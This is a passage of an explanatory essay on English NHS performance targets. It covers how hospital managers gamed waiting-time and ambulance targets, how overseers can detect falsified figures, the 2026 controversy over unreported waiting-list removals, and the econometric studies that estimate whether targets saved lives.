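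Later figures suggest that this was not an isolated case. A search of a national database of safety incidents, described by the Royal College of Ophthalmologists, found nearly 500 reports of lost or worsening vision after such delays between 2011 and 2013, about 130 of them involving severe harm. The College could not say how common the problem was, because nobody routinely collected data on patients not covered by a target. Besides the targets, shortages of doctors and rooms at many eye clinics contribute to the problem. In November 2025 the College, commenting on a parliamentary inquiry into waiting times, said that no specialty had more patients waiting for follow-ups than ophthalmology.

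### How honest managers learn to game

Whether targets do more than shuffle delays around depends partly on who is running the hospitals. Bevan and Hood divide providers into four types:

- *Saints* report their own failures, as St George's did, even if they do not share all of the government's aims.
- *Honest triers*, such as the heart unit at Bristol, broadly share the aims and leave bad news for others to find.
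- *Reactive gamers* also broadly share the aims, but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity.
- *Rational maniacs* do not share the aims and manipulate the data to hide what they are doing. Shipman is the example.

Getting managers to agree with a target's goal is not enough to prevent gaming. Reactive gamers may sincerely want emergency patients to be seen quickly and still leave them queuing in ambulances outside on a bad night.

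Governing by targets can work if most providers are saints or honest triers and stay that way. Bevan and Hood doubt that they will, and compare the process to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Suppose two hospitals both deal with 91 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, and the target is 95. One reports 91 per cent and loses a star. The other holds some patients outside in ambulances, reports 96 per cent and keeps its star. The first hospital's chief executive has now learned that honest reporting can lose a hospital a star, and if the board appoints a replacement, the successor will know this from the start.

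Soviet planners sometimes got honest answers from factory managers. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Joseph Berliner, who described "heroic periods" in which many people selflessly supplied the information planners needed to set demanding but realistic targets. He thought such periods were exceptional.

The English evidence for this drift towards gaming is limited, because nobody had followed the same managers over several years. Bevan and Hood judge it "not proven" that most English providers were honest to begin with, and think it unsafe to assume that the targets left them as honest as before. They base the second judgement on a few inquiries and on reasoning about the incentives.

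### One figure, four explanations

Suppose four hospitals each report that they dealt with 98 per cent of emergency patients in four hours. Each of Bevan and Hood's four explanations could be true of one of them, and each calls for a different check:

| What happened | How it could look in an English hospital | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Minor injuries have their own queue, and nobody else waits longer because of it | Repeated checks that find nothing wrong |
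| The hospital neglected unmeasured work | Staff moved from the wards to the emergency department | Complaints and incident reports from the wards |
| The hospital met the target but defeated its purpose | Patients wait outside in ambulances | A visit to the hospital entrance |
| The hospital missed the target and hid it | Staff changed the departure times | An audit of the records |

No single check covers all of these. An audit of the records would find nothing wrong at the second and third hospitals, and a visit to the entrance would find nothing wrong at the second and fourth. The minister cannot solve this by demanding 99 per cent, because all four hospitals could report that too.

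Combining many measures into a star rating did not solve the problem either. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care. A three-star trust could contain a scandalously bad service, and a trust with no stars an excellent one. They add that neither the deaths at Bristol nor Shipman's murders would have damaged the star rating of the organisation responsible, because the ratings gave such deaths little or no weight.

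### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of targets often cite Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where many patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry into how the NHS had let this happen. In *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, Francis (2013) described evidence from more than 250 witnesses and over a million pages of documents.

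In his covering letter to the health secretary, which HFMA's *The Francis report* summarises for NHS finance staff, Francis mainly blamed the trust's board. He criticised it for failing to listen to patients, correct problems, and tackle an "insidious negative culture" in which staff tolerated poor standards and senior doctors stayed out of management. He wrote that this failure was "in part" the result of allowing a focus on national access targets, such as those for waiting times, and on the trust's finances.

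Francis treated the targets as one of several causes, and as one that worked through the board's choices. Every hospital trust in England faced the same access targets, and most did not fail their patients like this, so the targets alone cannot explain the failure. They may still have made things worse, because a board that was not listening to patients could cite its waiting times as evidence that it was doing its job. Mid Staffordshire is also weak evidence about waiting-time targets in particular, because financial pressure could have had the same effect without them.

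The Mid Staffordshire case is stronger evidence about oversight. The regional health authority and the Department of Health had both scrutinised the trust before it applied for foundation status, which gives a trust more independence. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), local scrutiny committees and patient groups also detected no systemic failings. The failings came to light partly through attention to the trust's death rates, but mainly because a small group of patients and relatives kept complaining. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry, which Francis had led earlier, recounts how concerns about deaths and standards of care led to an investigation by the Healthcare Commission, then the inspectorate, and a highly critical report in March 2009.

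The relatives were not medical experts, but they could see whether anyone had helped a patient to drink or answered a call for help. An overseer who cannot judge a surgeon's decisions can still ask patients about this kind of care, without waiting for the annual death rate.

### From star ratings to league tables

The government was already preparing to abolish star ratings when Bevan and Hood wrote in 2006. Its new system still emphasised targets, but relied more on trusts' self-assessments and existing data than on site visits. Bevan and Hood feared this would make gaming harder to discover.

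The four-hour target continued after the star ratings ended, and from 2010–11 it required hospitals to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the NHS last met the target in 2013–14. The share of patients dealt with in time fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. About 10 per cent of visits to the larger departments now last 12 hours or more, up from around 3 per cent before the pandemic.

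Hospitals have more emergency staff than they did a few years ago, but they also have fewer free beds, and patients admitted through the emergency department stay longer. The National Audit Office warned in 2004 that further progress would depend on the rest of the hospital and on social care. A target can make managers use their beds better, as it did then, but an emergency department cannot meet it by effort alone if the wards are full. The government has set an interim target of 85 per cent for 2028–29.

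Public rankings of hospitals have also returned. In November 2024 the health secretary announced that NHS England, the body that runs the service, would assess trusts and publish the results. The first league tables followed in September 2025. Lower scores are better, and BBC News' *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named* reported that Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London, came top with 1.39 and the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn came bottom with 3.35.

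Under the methodology manual for NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, each measure gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and a trust's overall score is the average. Trusts that average less than 1.94 go into segment 1, the best of four. The line between segments 2 and 3 is 2.34, the mean for all organisations in 2025–26, and trusts that average more than 2.77 go into segment 4.

Nearly all measures count equally. If a trust has 30 scored measures, the gap between the best and worst possible score on any one of them changes its average by 3/30, or 0.1. The trust therefore gains much less from gaming one measure than it would have from gaming a key target in 2003. But a very bad death rate also worsens its average by only 0.1 points, which it can make up on other measures. Patient Safety Learning notes that the number of measures for hospital trusts rose from 23 to 35 in 2026–27,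 which reduces the weight of each one further.

Money is the exception, because a trust with a financial deficit cannot be placed higher than segment 3, however good its care. The league table lists every trust in segment 2 above every trust in segment 3, so a trust that scores 1.5 but has a deficit ranks below a trust that scores 2.3 and has balanced its books. In the last quarter of 2025–26, 108 trusts were in deficit. NHS England says that trusts must operate within their budgets, which is a legitimate demand for an overseer to make. But after Mid Staffordshire, where the board's focus on money was part of what went wrong, a deficit is an odd choice for the only failure that overrides everything else.

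The consequences are similar to those of 2001. Under NHS England's framework, the best trusts can get more freedom over how they run themselves and spend capital, while the worst may face legal enforcement and limits on senior managers' pay. Officials also separately rate each board's ability to improve, so the response does not depend on the score alone.

On its *NHS Oversight Framework* page about the league tables, NHS England warns that a higher rank does not make one trust better than another, because trusts treat different patients and do different work. In its example, one trust's results varied so much between measures that its true position could have been anywhere from 3rd to 90th. Between the last two quarters of 2025–26, 48 trusts changed segment for reasons other than a deficit, but in its summary NHS England identified only 18 trusts whose scores had probably changed by more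 than chance. Newspapers and boards may not read the warnings as closely as the ranks. The tables for April to June 2026, listed on NHS England's *NHS oversight framework* (2026) page, came out on 10 September.

Some of the old gaps remain. None of the access measures covers delayed follow-up appointments, so an eye clinic today has the same reason as the one in Bristol to see new patients first. NHS England also asks trusts how many patients they are treating in corridors, but does not score the answer. In May 2026 the number averaged 2,241 in emergency departments and 669 on wards. NHS England leaves some measures unscored because the data are not good enough, and others because a high number may only mean that staff report problems openly. Because corridor care is not scored, trusts have less reason to relabel a corridor, as one trust relabelled its trolleys in the early 2000s, but also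 less reason to move patients out of it.

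## Checking whether the reported figures are true

Some English trusts met their targets while keeping their records accurate, but others changed the records. A minister can detect such changes without medical training, for example by checking when an ambulance arrived. In the early 2000s the government seldom checked for this, although much of the data behind the star ratings came from the trusts. According to Bevan and Hood, officials ran some checks on whether the figures were complete and consistent, but most evidence of gaming turned up by chance, in inquiries and anecdotes.

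### Look for a spike at the target

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Accurately recorded times tail off smoothly beyond about six minutes, apart from some random variation. Graphs of the corrected times had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified calls that really took between eight and nine minutes.

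Suppose a service answers 1,000 life-threatening calls and changes 50 of the records:

| Response time | True number of calls | Number after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | 620 | 620 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 80 | 130 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 70 | 20 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Over 10 minutes | 170 | 170 |
| Share within 8 minutes | 70% | 75% |

The service now meets its 75 per cent target, and an overseer who receives only that overall result has no reason to doubt it. It is therefore worth asking for the whole distribution of times, minute by minute, because an overseer who sees it will wonder why so few crews took between eight and nine minutes.

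A spike can also have an innocent cause. Crews who round their times to the nearest minute or five minutes will produce one, but they will also produce spikes at times that are not targets. Or staff may really have worked faster as the limit approached. Emergency departments had a much smaller peak at four hours, and a nurse there can hurry a patient out after three hours and fifty minutes. An ambulance crew already driving as fast as it can has little room to speed up, so a spike in its times is more suspicious.

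Someone who falsified the times carefully could spread them between four and eight minutes and leave no spike. Trusts could also change which calls counted. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent, and it was unclear exactly when the clock started. The times alone would not show how a trust classed its calls or when it started the clock.

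### Ask the patients

Patients know roughly how long they spent in an emergency department and, unlike hospitals, have no star rating to protect. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had been. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69 per cent, when 139 of 158 hospital trusts were officially dealing with 90 per cent of patients in time. The survey therefore supports the claim that waits got shorter, but not the official figures for how many patients were dealt with within four hours.

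The 19-point gap does not necessarily mean that hospitals falsified their figures. The official figures included minor injuries units, which the survey may have left out, but based on the previous year's mix of visits, that would explain less than one point of the gap. People who waited a long time may have been more likely to reply to the survey, but for the 96 per cent figure to be true, they would have to have been about seven times as likely to reply as everyone else.

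Faulty memory is a better explanation. It would require about one in five of the patients who left in time to have remembered a longer stay, which is not absurd if many of them left shortly before the limit. The hospitals' own figures were not very reliable either. The National Audit Office found weaknesses in how departments recorded the time patients spent there, and some of the computer systems were over ten years old.

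An overseer can use the survey to find the hospitals where patients and records disagree most and look there next, but the survey can't show which of these explanations is right.

### Open the files

In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done it for about three years or more. The cases ranged from junior staff following an established procedure that was wrong to apparently deliberate manipulation of the figures. Four trusts found the problem themselves, and the other five cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

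These nine cases don't show how often such things happen. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, followed them up with spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of the trusts, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Bevan and Hood's range for gaming runs from 7 per cent, based on those three trusts, to 33 per cent, based on the ambulance trusts. The 7 per cent is a very rough estimate, because even if the Commission had picked the 41 trusts at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

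Most of the errors were not shown to be dishonest, so an overseer who treats every wrong figure as fraud will mostly punish people for bad filing.

Auditors can save work by starting with the records in the spike. In the ambulance example, ten records chosen at random from all 1,000 have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50 false ones. Ten chosen at random from the 130 with a recorded time of seven to eight minutes have a better than 99 per cent chance. But the auditor needs something to compare each record with, such as a recording of the crew's radio call, because an audit will find nothing wrong if staff altered the only record.

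### Look for patterns that honest work rarely produces

When no second record exists, the overseer has to look for signs of tampering in the data itself. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt did this in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using pupils' answers to each question on multiple-choice tests in Chicago's public schools for most of the 1990s. They suspected that some teachers were altering the answer sheets.

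They looked for two signs in each classroom. One was a jump in scores that disappeared the following year, since children who have learned something usually keep most of it. The other was a strange pattern of answers. Many pupils might give identical answers to the same run of questions, as they would if a teacher had hurriedly filled in the same block on sheet after sheet. Or pupils might get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

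Each sign has innocent explanations. A very good teacher may be followed by a poor one, and a class that has just covered a topic may give similar answers to questions on it. But honest classes should rarely show both signs. If 5 per cent of honest classes showed each sign and the two were unrelated, only 1 honest class in 400 would show both. If far more classes than that show both, the excess gives an estimate of how much cheating there is, even if nobody can be certain about any one teacher.

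Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or school administrators happened in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method would miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as Campbell would have expected.

The school system later retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision, which made it possible to check the method. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while classes that had made large gains with normal-looking answers kept those gains. The method could therefore separate good teachers from cheats without anyone watching a lesson.

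### Check that the flows add up

A waiting list allows a simpler check, because everybody who joins it has to be treated, leave for some other reason or still be waiting. Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 people on its list, adds 200 and records that it has finished with 150. There should be 1,050 left. If it reports 1,010, then 40 have gone without explanation. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) uses the same sum for the whole country:

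unreported removals = opening list + new cases − recorded completions − closing list

These removals are calculated as a remainder rather than counted directly, so a mistake in the number of new cases will also show up as a removal.

The check matters now because of the 18-week target, which requires 92 per cent of cases on the list for planned treatment to have waited no more than 18 weeks. The NHS has not met it for about a decade, and the government set an interim goal of 65 per cent for March 2026. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) gives the result as 65.3 per cent, up from 62.6 per cent in February. The list had 7.1 million cases but about 6 million people, because some were waiting for more than one treatment.

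During March the NHS recorded 1,953,170 new cases and 1,711,407 completions, which alone would have increased the waiting list by 241,763. Instead the list fell by about 110,000, and in NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* the health secretary called this the biggest monthly cut in 17 years. The list could fall only because 351,835 cases left it without a recorded completion, compared with 261,553 in February.

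HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, a report in a health service trade journal, said that experts attributed the "majority of the improvement" in March to this "record" spike. That attribution is about right for the size of the list. Some increase in removals was to be expected, because March had 22 working days and February had 20. If unreported removals had continued at February's daily rate, the list would have fallen by about 46,000.

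The 18-week figure is less clear. Suppose 7.1 million people are on a list and 62.5 per cent of them, about 4.44 million, have waited no more than 18 weeks. If a hospital system removes 100,000 people who have waited longer, the same 4.44 million make up about 63.4 per cent of the remaining 7 million, even though nobody has been treated any sooner.

There were about 90,000 more unreported removals in March than in February. Even if all the extra cases had waited over 18 weeks, removing them would have raised the figure by only about 0.8 points. It rose by 2.7, so most of the rise must have another cause. But the NHS beat its goal by only 0.3 points, and would have missed it with about 33,000 more long waiters on the list. The number of extra removals is not enough to tell whether they made the difference, because that depends on how long those people had been waiting.

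The spike also looks less unusual as a share of everyone who left the list. Unreported removals made up about 17 per cent of all removals in March, compared with an average of 14 per cent since 2021 and 17 per cent before the pandemic.

### Cleaning the list, and being paid for it

Most waiting lists contain entries that should not be there. Some patients have paid for private treatment or moved abroad, and others are listed twice because two doctors referred them. The NHS calls finding these entries *validation*. It ranges from deleting duplicates to having a clinician check whether a patient's symptoms have gone. Removing these entries makes the list more accurate and also makes the hospital look better.

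Validation can produce unreported removals even when the patient was treated. If a clerk discovers in March that a patient had the operation in January, the case disappears from the list without appearing as a completion, because hospitals may report only March's completions in the March return, unless the hospital later revises its January figures. The rules also allow patients who miss their first appointment to drop out of the count without a completion.

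The government has paid for some of this work. Andrew (2026), a letter from the opposition's health spokesman to the statistics regulator, lists what ministers have told Parliament about the payments. Providers got £33 for each "clock stop" (the end of a recorded wait) above an agreed baseline. The payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, enough for about 986,000 clock stops if all of it was paid at that rate.

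LBC, following a story in The Telegraph, reported that hospitals receive £33 for every patient they take off the list in this way. The ministers' answer was narrower, covering only clock stops above the baseline. NHS England argues that the payments encourage hospitals to record completions on time, and if they do, unreported removals should fall. But a hospital could also earn the £33 by wrongly stopping a patient's clock.

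During a validation sprint from April to June 2025, hospitals removed around 250,000 more cases than in the same period a year earlier. The government has not estimated whether this was worth the money, and the health department holds no central count of the cases that validation removed. Its guidance says that a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and that the patient and their family doctor must get a letter. Ministers have given MPs no figures on how often hospitals follow this guidance.

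### What the Nuffield Trust and NHS England say

The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, drew attention to the missing cases before the March spike. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) found an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over two years. In May 2025 the NHS completed only 86 cases for every 100 new ones, yet the waiting list was falling. Watson and Fisher concluded that recorded treatment could not explain the fall, and that nobody could tell from public data how many of the removed patients had been treated.

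In the Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* (2026), its deputy research director called removals from the waiting list "a legitimate process" but said the government should be open about it if removals played a big part in the list's fall. The King's Fund, another think tank, went further and attributed the fall between September 2024 and May 2025 to an increase in unreported removals.

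According to LBC, NHS England has called it "completely misleading" to say that the list fell because of removals, and credits record amounts of care. Its best evidence comes from a separate set of individual records, in which hospitals had entered a reason for about 113,000 unreported removals in 2025. Of these patients, 49 per cent had started treatment, almost the same share as among reported completions (50 per cent). NHS England also linked the removals to hospital records and found that at least 73 per cent involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions.

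This is good evidence against the idea that unreported removals are mostly patients nobody has seen. If they were, the 3.18 million unreported removals in 2025–26 would be a far larger scandal than anyone has alleged. Without these removals, the list would have grown by almost 2.9 million that year.

The recorded reasons for removal are weaker evidence than they appear. They cover only about 4 per cent of a year's unreported removals, and hospitals that enter a reason may also be more careful about whom they remove. The 73 per cent who had "some care" were not necessarily treated, since that figure would include a patient who saw a consultant, needed a new hip and was removed from the list without getting one. The other 27 per cent would amount to up to about 860,000 cases a year, although some of those patients had care that the records missed.

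Ministers have described the figures too generously. In Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026), a transcript of questions in Parliament, a health minister says that over 85 per cent of removals are "a result of patient care". A week later the same minister gave the underlying totals in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026): 18.6 million of the year's 21.8 million removals were completions. But NHS England estimates that only about half of completions happen because a patient starts treatment. The rest include patients whom a consultant saw and decided not to treat, which is care, but also patients who declined treatment or died while waiting.

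In its reply to Andrew's letter, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that the waiting list statistics still meet its standards, but that they do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment, and do not show whether removed patients later return to the list. It wants NHS England to publish more about why cases end.

### What happened after March

The list grew again in April. *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (Nuffield Trust, 2026) reports that the push to meet the March goal came with over £100 million of extra funding. *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (Turner, 2026) reports that the list had reached 7.37 million by August, after rising for a second month in a row. That is about 260,000 more than in March, and reverses most of the fall of 312,000 over the year before.

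The share within 18 weeks held up better, at around 65 per cent, according to *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026). The article reports on the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026), which projects that, on recent trends, treating 92 per cent of patients will take 35 weeks, not 18, by the end of this Parliament. The next interim goal is 70 per cent within 18 weeks by March 2027.

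A rebound does not show that the March removals were wrong. The Health Foundation points to a rise in referrals, and hospitals may have stopped the extra evening and weekend clinics they ran before the deadline. But patients removed by mistake would also push the list up when their doctors referred them again.

If the hospital then treats them as new cases, their waits start again from zero. In the earlier example, removing 100,000 long waiters raised the 18-week figure from 62.5 to 63.4 per cent. If all of them came back as new cases, the list would return to 7.1 million but the figure would rise further, to 63.9 per cent. Wrongful removals would therefore produce a stable percentage on a growing list, although a rise in ordinary referrals would too. One MP asked the health secretary how the statistics would show a patient who had waited a year, gone through repeated validation and still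 needed treatment. The health secretary did not answer directly.

### What would settle it

An unreported removal is not by itself evidence of gaming, because patients can also lose their place by accident. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (Dresti, 2026), a report by England's health safety investigators, warns that patients can "drop off" the worklists in the electronic referral system. For example, according to Watson and Fisher, referrals still waiting for an appointment slot leave one such list automatically after 180 days without any action. A patient lost this way is as badly off as one a manager removed to meet a target.

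It would help to know whether removals cluster among people who have waited just over 18 weeks, at trusts just short of their goals and in the last weeks before a deadline. Such a pattern would not be conclusive, since honest clerks also start with the oldest cases, which are the most likely to be out of date, and may be busiest in March because the money is available then. But if removals were much more common at 19 weeks than at 17, the age of the records would be unlikely to explain the difference.

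The most direct evidence would come from the patients. Someone independent of the trusts could phone a random sample of 1,000 people removed from the list in March, which would be enough to estimate most shares to within about three percentage points. The callers would ask whether each person had been treated, knew they were off the list and had since gone back on it. If nearly all had been treated or no longer wanted treatment, NHS England's account of the removals would be right. If many were still waiting for a call from the hospital, the March figure would be wrong, even if the hospitals had not meant to mislead anyone.

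On its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* page, NHS England promised a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals in summer and autumn 2026, and said it would work with trusts to improve their records. That should explain more of the missing cases. The callers would need a doctor to review some of the notes to find out whether hospitals also removed people who still needed an operation.

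## Finding out whether a target did more good than harm

With accurate figures, a minister would know whether hospitals had met a target, but not whether the target was worth having. Hospitals might have met it anyway, since the NHS was also getting more money in those years. Proof of gaming does not settle the question either, because a target that leads some hospitals to cheat may still lead others to treat people sooner.

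In both cases the minister needs to know what would have happened without the target. Researchers studying the American job-training programme could find this out by assigning applicants at random. The English targets applied to every hospital at once, so economists needed another method. They compared England with Scotland for planned treatment, but had no such comparison for emergency departments, so there they used the pattern of waiting times.

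### Scotland without the terror

Scotland took over responsibility for its own health service in 1999. Until then, Scotland and England had followed much the same policy on waiting times. England then lowered its maximum wait year by year, published each hospital's figures and threatened managers' jobs. Scotland kept its existing 12-month guarantee, with little pressure to meet it, and did not publish waiting times for each hospital. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this difference to estimate what the English regime had achieved.

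Their method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in England and subtracts the change in Scotland. The table shows the share of people on the waiting list who had waited six months or more, worked out from hospital discharge records:

| | 1997–98 | 2003–04 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 27.1% | 18.4% | −8.7 points |
| Scotland | 16.0% | 17.6% | +1.6 points |
| England's change minus Scotland's | | | −10.3 points |

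If England's share would otherwise have risen as Scotland's did, the targets lowered it by 10.3 points. Subtracting Scotland's change from England's removes the effect of any lasting difference between the countries, such as Scotland's higher health spending per head, and of anything that affected both equally. The 10.3 points would still include the effect of anything else that changed in only one country.

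The estimate therefore depends on waits in the two countries moving in parallel had there been no targets. Propper and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries' trends before the targets began, which is reassuring, but they had only three years to check. England also started with far more long waits, so it may simply have had more room to improve.

The estimate is more convincing for 2003–04 than for 2001–02. By 2001–02, Scotland's share had risen by 4.3 points since 1997–98, while England's had fallen by only 1.8. Most of the estimated effect that year therefore depends on assuming that England would have had the same rise as Scotland without the targets. If Scottish hospitals had troubles of their own in 2001, there is little reason to credit the English targets with preventing such a rise. By 2003–04, most of the gap came from England's improvement.

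More money and staff could also explain the shorter waits. Using the published waiting lists, Propper and colleagues estimated that the targets cut the share of patients waiting six months or more by an average of 6.1 percentage points over the four years from 2000–01. The estimate fell to 4.6 points when they allowed for health spending per head, and to 3.7 when they allowed for the number of NHS staff. The staffing adjustment may remove too much, because if managers hired nurses to meet the target, those nurses are part of the target's effect.

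All these estimates are too large to be due to chance according to the usual tests, but the tests treat 48 quarterly figures as separate pieces of evidence when the comparison is between only one country with the targets and one without.

### Which patients are on the list?

Scotland appeared to be doing much better on the published figures, but its published list left out patients who had put off an admission and others whom doctors considered a low priority. That list showed almost nobody waiting 12 months or more throughout the period, while on the full list the share who had waited that long never fell below 8.8 per cent. In December 2002 the published list had about 79,000 people and the full list had about 109,000.

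England counted patients who had turned down an admission date, but generally restarted their wait from that point. This made its success look more complete than it was. The published share of patients waiting 12 months or more reached zero by the deadline in March 2003. In the discharge records, where waits are measured from the original decision to admit, the share never fell below 2.4 per cent.

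Propper and colleagues therefore made each estimate three times. The table gives the estimated fall in England relative to Scotland, in percentage points:

| Length of wait | Discharge records | Scotland's published list | Scotland's full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or more | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 9 months or more | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 12 months or more | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

England improved relative to Scotland whichever data are used, although the choice of data changes which country looks better. The smaller estimates of the improvement are probably safer to rely on, because hospitals often did not record how long people on Scotland's deferred list had waited, and nobody was checking those records closely.

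Even on the smaller estimates, the share waiting 12 months or more fell by about 60 per cent of its 1997 level, and the share waiting six months or more fell by about 20 per cent. The limit became six months only in 2005, after the period studied. So hospitals do not seem to have met the limits just by moving people from very long waits to fairly long ones.

The comparison with Scotland cannot show whether the targets, the published figures or the threat of dismissal caused the improvement, since England introduced them together. A comparison with Wales may help separate their effects. According to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), England and Wales had similar policies, hospitals and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. In annual figures cited by Propper and colleagues, the share of patients waiting over six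 months fell sharply in England but not in Wales, which suggests that the consequences for failing hospitals mattered. But Propper and colleagues also mention that Wales abandoned its waiting-time targets for a while after 1999, so the consequences were not the only difference.

### Did other patients pay for it?

Propper and colleagues estimated that the targets saved patients a total of about 580,000 months a year of waiting beyond six months. Using an earlier estimate that people would pay about £100 to avoid a month on the list, they valued this at £58 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. They consider that a minimum because it leaves out patients whose waits fell from, say, five months to three. But if hospitals neglected other patients to meet the targets, the harm could easily cancel out a gain of that size, and the data could not show whether they did.

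The same economists looked for such neglect in a later study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). They again compared England with Scotland, and also compared English hospitals under different amounts of pressure from the targets. They found that waits had fallen, that hospitals had not diverted activity from less closely monitored care, and that patients had not left hospital in worse health.

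This is good evidence against the worst fears about planned surgery, but weaker evidence about patients who were never admitted to hospital. The people who lost their sight in Bristol were outpatients waiting for follow-up appointments, so a study of patients' health when they leave hospital would not have included them.

### Estimating the effect of the four-hour target from its own spike

The four-hour target is harder to evaluate, because nobody systematically collected data on emergency waits before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, addressed this problem by using the behaviour the target produced. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013, when most hospitals were close to meeting the target.

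Over 10 per cent of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three economists worked. Data from a large Californian hospital without the target showed no such spike. Tax economists had already developed a way to learn from crowding of this kind, which they call *bunching*. Gruber and colleagues adapted it in four steps:

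1. Count how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arriving.
2. Set aside the intervals between 180 and 400 minutes, where the target seems to have changed people's behaviour.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining intervals and continue it across the gap. This estimates how many patients would have left at each time without the target.
4. Compare the curve with what happened. There are more patients than the curve predicts just before four hours, and fewer afterwards.

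The economists chose 180 minutes as one end of the gap by looking at where the pattern changes. They moved the other end until the number of extra patients leaving before four hours matched the number missing afterwards, because the extra patients would otherwise have left later.

By one estimate, the target shortened the average visit by 7 minutes. The estimated saving was 21 minutes for patients in the affected range and 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed over four hours but left before the limit. Starting the gap at 160 or 200 minutes made little difference to these results. The last digits of the recorded times suggested that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of them, so falsified times were not a large part of the spike.

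The method assumes that the target did not affect people who left within three hours. This would be wrong if doctors made them wait longer while dealing with somebody at three hours and fifty minutes. Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption by checking what happened to new arrivals when many patients were close to the limit. New arrivals whom they expected to leave within three hours did not wait noticeably longer. Those whom they expected to stay longer did, so part of the time saved for some longer-stay patients was added to the waits of others.

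### From minutes to deaths

Deaths are harder to compare, because people who stay longest in an emergency department tend to be the sickest. When the target moves some of them into the fourth hour, the death rate for that hour rises even if the target has harmed nobody.

Gruber and colleagues therefore estimated the death rate they would expect if the target had moved patients forward without affecting their health:

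expected death rate = ρ × A + (1 − ρ) × B

Here ρ is the share of patients who would have left in the fourth hour anyway. Without the target, the death rate would have been A for these patients and B for those who would have stayed longer.

Suppose that 1,000 patients leave in the fourth hour. Of these, 600 would have left then anyway, and 2.5 per cent of them die within 30 days. The other 400 left earlier because of the target, and 3.5 per cent of them would have died within 30 days without it. We would therefore expect 15 + 14 = 29 deaths without the target. If only 25 people die, the target has saved four lives. The split between the groups is invented, but the totals match the economists' estimates, in which 2.5 per cent of patients died within 30 days instead of the expected 2.9 per cent, a fall of about 14 per cent.

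The same method showed that doctors had changed their decisions. They admitted about 42.5 per cent of these patients to hospital, against an expected 37.9 per cent, and ordered about 5 per cent more tests. The extra admissions did not lead to significantly more procedures or days in hospital, so doctors probably admitted many of the extra patients just to meet the time target.

The estimate for deaths depends heavily on which patients the staff hurried along. B comes from patients who still stayed over four hours. If those were the most unstable patients, whom doctors sensibly refused to move, B is too high and the estimate overstates how many deaths the target prevented. In the example, if the 400 had faced a risk of 2.5 per cent, the whole effect would disappear. This is a serious possibility, since the government had lowered the original target to 98 per cent because some patients needed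 longer.

Gruber and colleagues answer that a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any moment and about as many doctors on shift, so staff seldom had to choose between patients. They add that the patients staff did move forward were about as old as the others and about as likely to have come by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories. If these patients were also sicker in ways that were not recorded, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

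These checks make it less likely that doctors chose healthier patients, but do not rule it out. Age, sex, medical history and arrival by ambulance together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in who died. That figure may be low partly because rare events are always hard to predict, but a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is getting worse when none of those facts has changed.

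### Fourteen per cent or three?

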